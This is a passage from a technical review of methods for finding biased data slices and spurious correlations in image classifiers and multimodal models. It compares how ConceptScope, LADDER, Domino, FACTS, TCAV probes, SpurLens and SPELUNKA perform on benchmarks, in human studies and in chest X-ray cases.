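The procedure also fits the design of the benchmarks. In the six-class NICO++, each context is paired with one class, so the bias concepts of the other five classes correspond to each class's five true slices. A method that works from errors has to find the relevant contexts among all the ways the images differ. ConceptScope wouldn't search for a failure whose attribute isn't typical of another class. If a classifier failed on sea turtles in aquariums, for example, the retrieval would find them only if some other class was often photographed in an aquarium.

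ConceptScope's scores hardly change with the strength of the correlation (0.73, 0.73 and 0.74), as expected if it recognises the same contexts in the same 1,800 test images each time. The overlap between NICO++ contexts may partly explain why the scores fall short of 1.

The result is still not trivial, because each true slice is only a sixth of its class in the test set and ConceptScope learned its concepts without labels for the contexts. It is good evidence that a developer can find the biased contexts in a dataset without training a classifier, but it isn't evidence that ConceptScope is better than FACTS at finding where a classifier fails.

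### LADDER

Ghosh and colleagues compared LADDER, which asks a language model to propose biases from retrieved sentences, with Domino and FACTS on Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift, a set of chest X-rays and two sets of mammograms. In the X-rays the known bias is the chest drain, and in the mammograms it is calcifications, small calcium deposits that a network can use as a shortcut to a diagnosis. They examined a ResNet-50 classifier for the photographs and X-rays and an EfficientNet-B5 classifier for the mammograms.

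The LADDER paper reports that LADDER had a higher Precision@10 than Domino and FACTS in all the experiments, improving on them by 50% on the medical images. Taken literally, this means that FACTS scored below 1.0 on Waterbirds in that paper's tests, although the two earlier studies gave it a perfect score. FACTS, like Domino, can therefore score differently on the same dataset when different researchers test it.

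LADDER's larger gain on medical images is plausible. Ghosh and colleagues credit it to LADDER's use of the classifier's own features and to the language model's medical knowledge. But LADDER also receives sentences from radiology reports, which mention drains and calcifications, and the clustering in Domino and FACTS uses no such text. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reports from that of the language model's reasoning. Still, it covers biases that are more realistic than a pasted background, and it is one of the few direct comparisons with both Domino and FACTS.

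### Which datasets still separate the methods

The official version of Waterbirds no longer separates good methods. FACTS, ViG-Bias and ConceptScope all have perfect scores, and Failure Directions and Bias-to-Text score 0.9 or above. The best methods score nearly as high on the usual CelebA task, though weaker ones still score clearly lower, such as Bias-to-Text at 0.64. With one true slice and ten images, the CelebA task is also too coarse to distinguish methods near the maximum score.

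The resampled Waterbirds set is harder, and Precision@10 ranges from 0 to 0.83. But the set has only 44 waterbirds on land, too few for fine distinctions between methods. On MetaShift with the joint model, Domino, GEORGE and CB-SLICE are within 0.07 of one another on Precision@10, and only MGF separates them clearly. On MNIST-Sum, CB-SLICE scores higher than the rest but has no room to improve, and the classes and concepts are much simpler than those of photographs.

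NICO++ is the most useful of these datasets for further comparison because it has 30 true slices and scores range from 0.19 to 0.74, so even the best method has room to improve. Konforti and colleagues did not test CB-SLICE on it, and they also left FACTS, ViG-Bias and ConceptScope out of their comparison. Running CB-SLICE on NICO++ would require concept labels, and the public annotations cover only the six contexts that define the true slices. A fair test would need a broader list of concepts, written by someone who didn't know which contexts mattered.

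## Whether success on known biases carries over to unknown ones

Several methods now recover the Waterbirds backgrounds almost perfectly, but they may not do as well on biases nobody has noticed, which are the ones a developer needs to find. A bias becomes a benchmark only after someone has noticed, named and labelled it, so the known biases may be the ones that are easiest to see and describe. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) object in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* that tests against annotated groups measure only whether a method can find errors that people have already found.

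### Planted signals that the user does not know about

One way to test the inference is to plant a bias and keep it secret from the user. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* with three signals: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. Using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, they added a signal to the training images of one class. To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as biased if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the class trained with the signal. For comparison, they used normal networks in which fewer than 10% switched.

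They tested three types of explanation:

- Heatmaps from four methods based on gradients.
- Concept scores from TCAV. The user collects images that show a concept, and a linear classifier finds a direction in the network's activations that separates them from other images. The score is the share of images for which a small step in that direction raises the output for a class.
- Rankings of the training images by their influence on a prediction.

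When the user knew about the tag and examined X-rays containing it, the heatmaps usually marked it. On the hand X-rays, the heatmaps' similarity to an ideal map of the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. But a normal network, which ignored the tag, still produced heatmaps with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network uses it.

To simulate a user who did not know about the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' heatmaps on X-rays without it. The similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for the fourth. They concluded that the heatmaps gave no clear warning. A similarity of 0.35 is weak on their own scale, so the bias did change the heatmaps, but a user normally has no unbiased network for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply to this work, argues that explanations often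 contain information about a spurious signal in a form that people can't perceive.

TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes when the user tested them as concepts, but did not reliably reveal the blur. When the user tested only clinical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, its scores did not differ significantly between biased and normal networks.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. They warned some participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives median ratings.

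| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Biased network, no warning | Biased network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the biased network. Without a warning, heatmaps and TCAV lowered the median rating by a point, to 3, which is neutral.

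Sun, Koch and Baumgartner reached a more favourable conclusion in *Right for the Wrong Reason* (2023). They planted a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a dark slanted edge in 0 to 100% of the CheXpert X-rays that showed an enlarged heart. They then tested five explanation methods on a ResNet-50. They also tested Attri-Net, a classifier that maps the evidence for each disease and predicts from those maps. None of these methods uses concepts. The main score was the share of the planted pixels that fell within the top 10% of an explanation.

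Attri-Net gave the most balanced results. SHAP, which estimates how much each region contributes to a prediction, did very well on the tag but poorly on the lines. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method, scored about the same whether or not the classifier relied on the signal.

The different conclusions are compatible. Sun and colleagues tested methods that Adebayo and colleagues had not, and they scored explanations only on images where adding the signal changed the prediction. Choosing those images and scoring the pixels both require knowing the signal. Sun and colleagues showed that some maps mark a planted signal, but left testing whether a person would notice it to future work.

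Newer methods no longer require the user to think of the tag. Gradient probes and ConceptScope learn concepts from images, while LADDER and HiBug2 have a language model propose attributes. These methods can also search images that contain the signal, which Adebayo and colleagues' simulated user never examined. The blur may still be hard to find. Adebayo and colleagues expected the automatic concept discovery of their time, which grouped image segments, to find the tag but not the blur. HiBug2 can label an image's sharpness, so planted blur would be a good test for it.

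### What people conclude from a slice

Johnson and colleagues tested how well people can name a weakness after looking at a slice, using errors that nobody had planted. They trained a ResNet-18 to detect objects in MS-COCO photographs, then ran Domino and PlaneSpot on images of aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. As a baseline, they made slices from random images in which the network missed the object.

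The 15 participants were computing students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each received 12 slices and saw the top 20 images from each slice, with the network's mistakes marked. For each slice, they described a group on which they thought the network underperformed, such as "broccoli on pizza", and selected the images that matched their description.

To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to find photographs that matched its description and confirmed the matches by hand. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on up to 40 matching photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on 100 typical images of the object. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

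| Source of the slices | Correct hypotheses | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's lead over the baseline was statistically significant. That lead supports part of the inference from known biases to unknown ones, since a method that does well on benchmarks also helped people describe weaknesses that had no ground-truth labels. But the ranking of the methods did not carry over. PlaneSpot had beaten Domino in the earlier test on MS-COCO by Plumb and colleagues. In the human study, Domino did better than PlaneSpot, but the difference was not significant.

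The 73% may also be too high. As Johnson and colleagues define the check, the matching photographs come from the same images that the methods searched, so some may have been in the slice itself. This overlap could be greater for Domino, because Domino groups images by their CLIP embeddings and the check also used CLIP to retrieve the photographs.

Hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when most of the images fitted the description. When at least 15 of the 20 images did, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Johnson and colleagues suggest that, as in the earlier zebra example, the methods select only the images in a group that the classifier gets wrong. Researchers using a benchmark already know that the matching group has low accuracy, but a user looking for an unknown bias has to check the accuracy of the whole group.

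Participants also disagreed about what the slices showed. Three participants described each slice. Their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and all different for 30%.

### Concept directions that track something else

A named concept would seem to settle such disagreements, but the name can be wrong. Researchers often find a concept's direction as TCAV does, by training a linear classifier, called a probe, on a network's activations. They commonly judge the direction by the probe's accuracy on new images. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed that this can mislead by building probes that were wrong on purpose:

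1. They trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with a concept, such as a horse, and 50 without it.
2. They ran this probe on other images without a horse and collected 50 that it wrongly reported as having one.
3. They trained a second probe to separate those 50 false alarms from ordinary images without a horse.

None of the second probe's training images contained a horse. Across 148 object concepts in a ResNet-50, these false probes still detected the concept with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The false and ordinary probes' directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet".

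The false alarms for "horse" could include cows, whose legs and fur resemble a horse's. A false probe may therefore track real parts of the object as well as its surroundings. A second experiment tested the effect of the surroundings directly by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with random ones.

| Probe | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, random backgrounds | Share of positive evidence inside the object |
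|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary, same weights at every position | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Segmentation | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Segmentation, same weights at every position | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

The accuracy of ordinary probes fell almost to chance on images with pasted backgrounds. These backgrounds look unnatural, which could lower accuracy by itself, but the first segmentation probe lost only about 4 points on the same kind of images.

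One proposed remedy is a segmentation probe, which learns to mark the region that the object occupies, so its training discourages it from using the background. Another gives a feature the same weight wherever it appears in the image. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also recommend mapping which parts of an image a probe responds to. Their maps for "building" often highlighted an upper corner of the picture, possibly because the probe was detecting sky. None of the probes fully matched its concept. Segmentation also requires outlines of the object, so it doesn't suit a concept such as brightness.

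Such errors matter more when the bias is unknown. If a "horse" direction mostly represents pasture, a user could conclude that a classifier relies on horses when it relies on pasture. CB-SLICE's concepts carry the same risk.

### Unexplained gaps in chest X-rays

In medical imaging, researchers have used slice discovery to explain a failure with an unknown cause. Earlier studies had found that chest X-ray classifiers performed differently for men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) looked for the reason by clustering the classifier's features. They ranked the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label.

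For collapsed lungs, their search rediscovered the chest-drain bias. The paper says that the worst slices had more drains than average among X-rays with a collapsed lung and fewer among those without. If the classifier relied on drains, the pattern should be the reverse. The paper's description is probably a mistake, because the classifier was more confident of a collapsed lung when a drain was present, for both sexes and both labels.

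Drains could explain the difference between the sexes because, among the labelled CheXpert patients without a collapsed lung, 23.0% of men had a drain and 14.7% of women did. Olesen and colleagues tested this by making drains equally common among the men and women in the test set. The difference in AUC between the sexes was significant before the change (p < 0.001) but not after it (p > 0.1). A non-significant result doesn't prove that the gap disappeared, but it is good evidence for the explanation, because the gap should shrink if drains caused it.

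Their second finding concerns atelectasis, a condition in which part of the lung loses air. On looking through the best and worst slices, they suspected that the classifier relied on the cables of heart monitors, and labelled 100 images from each slice to check:

| X-rays | Worst slice, with cables | Best slice, with cables |
|---|---|---|
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

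We would expect this pattern if the classifier treated cables as a sign of the disease. But the researchers are not radiologists, and they did not balance the data for cables or remove the cables. Patients on a heart monitor may be sicker, and their X-rays may differ in other ways. Bias from cables is therefore a promising hypothesis, but it has weaker support than bias from drains, which earlier researchers had already identified and labelled.

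### Searches in multimodal models

Multimodal language models answer questions about images in text. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) say in *SpurLens* that Waterbirds and CelebA do not challenge these models. Those datasets suit classifiers that learn a planted correlation from the training images, but a multimodal model can answer without training on them. Its biases come from other data, so researchers have to search for them in ordinary photographs.

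SpurLens begins by having GPT-4 list objects and backgrounds that often accompany a target, such as a road with a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranks photographs of the target by how clearly each cue appears. SpurLens shows the model the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking, asks whether the target is present, and computes

$$\text{gap}=P(\text{yes}\mid\text{target, cue})-P(\text{yes}\mid\text{target, no cue})$$

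It repeats this with photographs that don't contain the target, to find cues that make the model report something that isn't there. For each target, it keeps the cue with the largest gap. The averages on MS-COCO were:

| Model | Target recognised, with cue | Target recognised, without cue | Absent target reported, with cue | Absent target reported, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
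| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |

Keeping only the largest of many gaps exaggerates the effect. Suppose a model recognises a target in 80% of photographs and 20 independent cues have no effect. With 100 photographs at each end of the ranking, the largest gap would still average about 10 points by chance. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and report that the gaps were statistically significant. People who checked whether the cues were present agreed with the detector on 93% of the MS-COCO images they reviewed. Measuring each chosen cue again on new photographs would remove the exaggeration.

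*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) searches for associations in image retrieval, where a model such as CLIP ranks images by how well they fit a phrase. Retrieval has no class labels, so there are no errors to cluster. The method captions every image, extracts the things the captions mention, and compares how often each appears among the top-ranked images with how often it appears in the whole collection. In a set of face photographs, for example, one model ranked smiling people higher for "good".

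Captions can be biased too, but Parent and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this doesn't reverse the direction of a finding. If the captioner mentions a feature in a share $\alpha$ of the images that have it and a share $\beta$ of those that don't, the expected observed difference is

$$\Delta_{obs}=(\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{true}$$

With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, a true difference of 20 points would appear as 10. The proof assumes both shares are the same for top-ranked images as for the rest. Suppose half the people are smiling in both sets, but the top-ranked images are clearer and the captioner mentions 80% of their smiles. The method would report a 10-point difference where none exists.

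To confirm a finding, Parent and colleagues resampled the images 1,000 times and kept only differences whose 95% interval excluded zero. They also repeated the query "person" on a second collection of faces, where 14 of the 15 associations they could compare had the same direction as in the first. For example, one model's preference for images captioned "Asian woman" was 18.7 points in the first collection and 16.8 in the second. The associations are therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one collection, but a consistent captioning error could appear in both.

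### Whether confirmation is enough

A developer who can confirm findings arguably doesn't need benchmark success to carry over to unknown biases. Evidence that a classifier fails on a group is just as strong even if the method that suggested the group did badly on Waterbirds. False leads waste only the time spent checking them. At the rates in the human study, a user would need to check about four hypotheses based on Domino's slices to find three real weaknesses, or about nine based on randomly chosen mistakes.

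How much confirmation is needed depends on the claim. Low accuracy on new images that fit a description justifies collecting more of them or restricting where the classifier is used. A claim about the cause needs more evidence. Balancing the drains comes closer to testing the cause, and the test with firemen and peafowl by Păduraru and colleagues is more direct still. ConceptScope's associations in ImageNet and CB-SLICE's explanation of the misclassified landbirds have not been tested this way.

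Researchers can also confirm only the biases that a search returns. SpurLens excludes cues that its detector can't find reliably, such as sunlight, and its developers say that it favours precision over completeness. If it returns nothing for a target, the model could still rely on sunlight. Estimating how often a search misses biases requires known biases, so benchmarks are still necessary. Their estimates will be too optimistic if unknown biases are harder to find.
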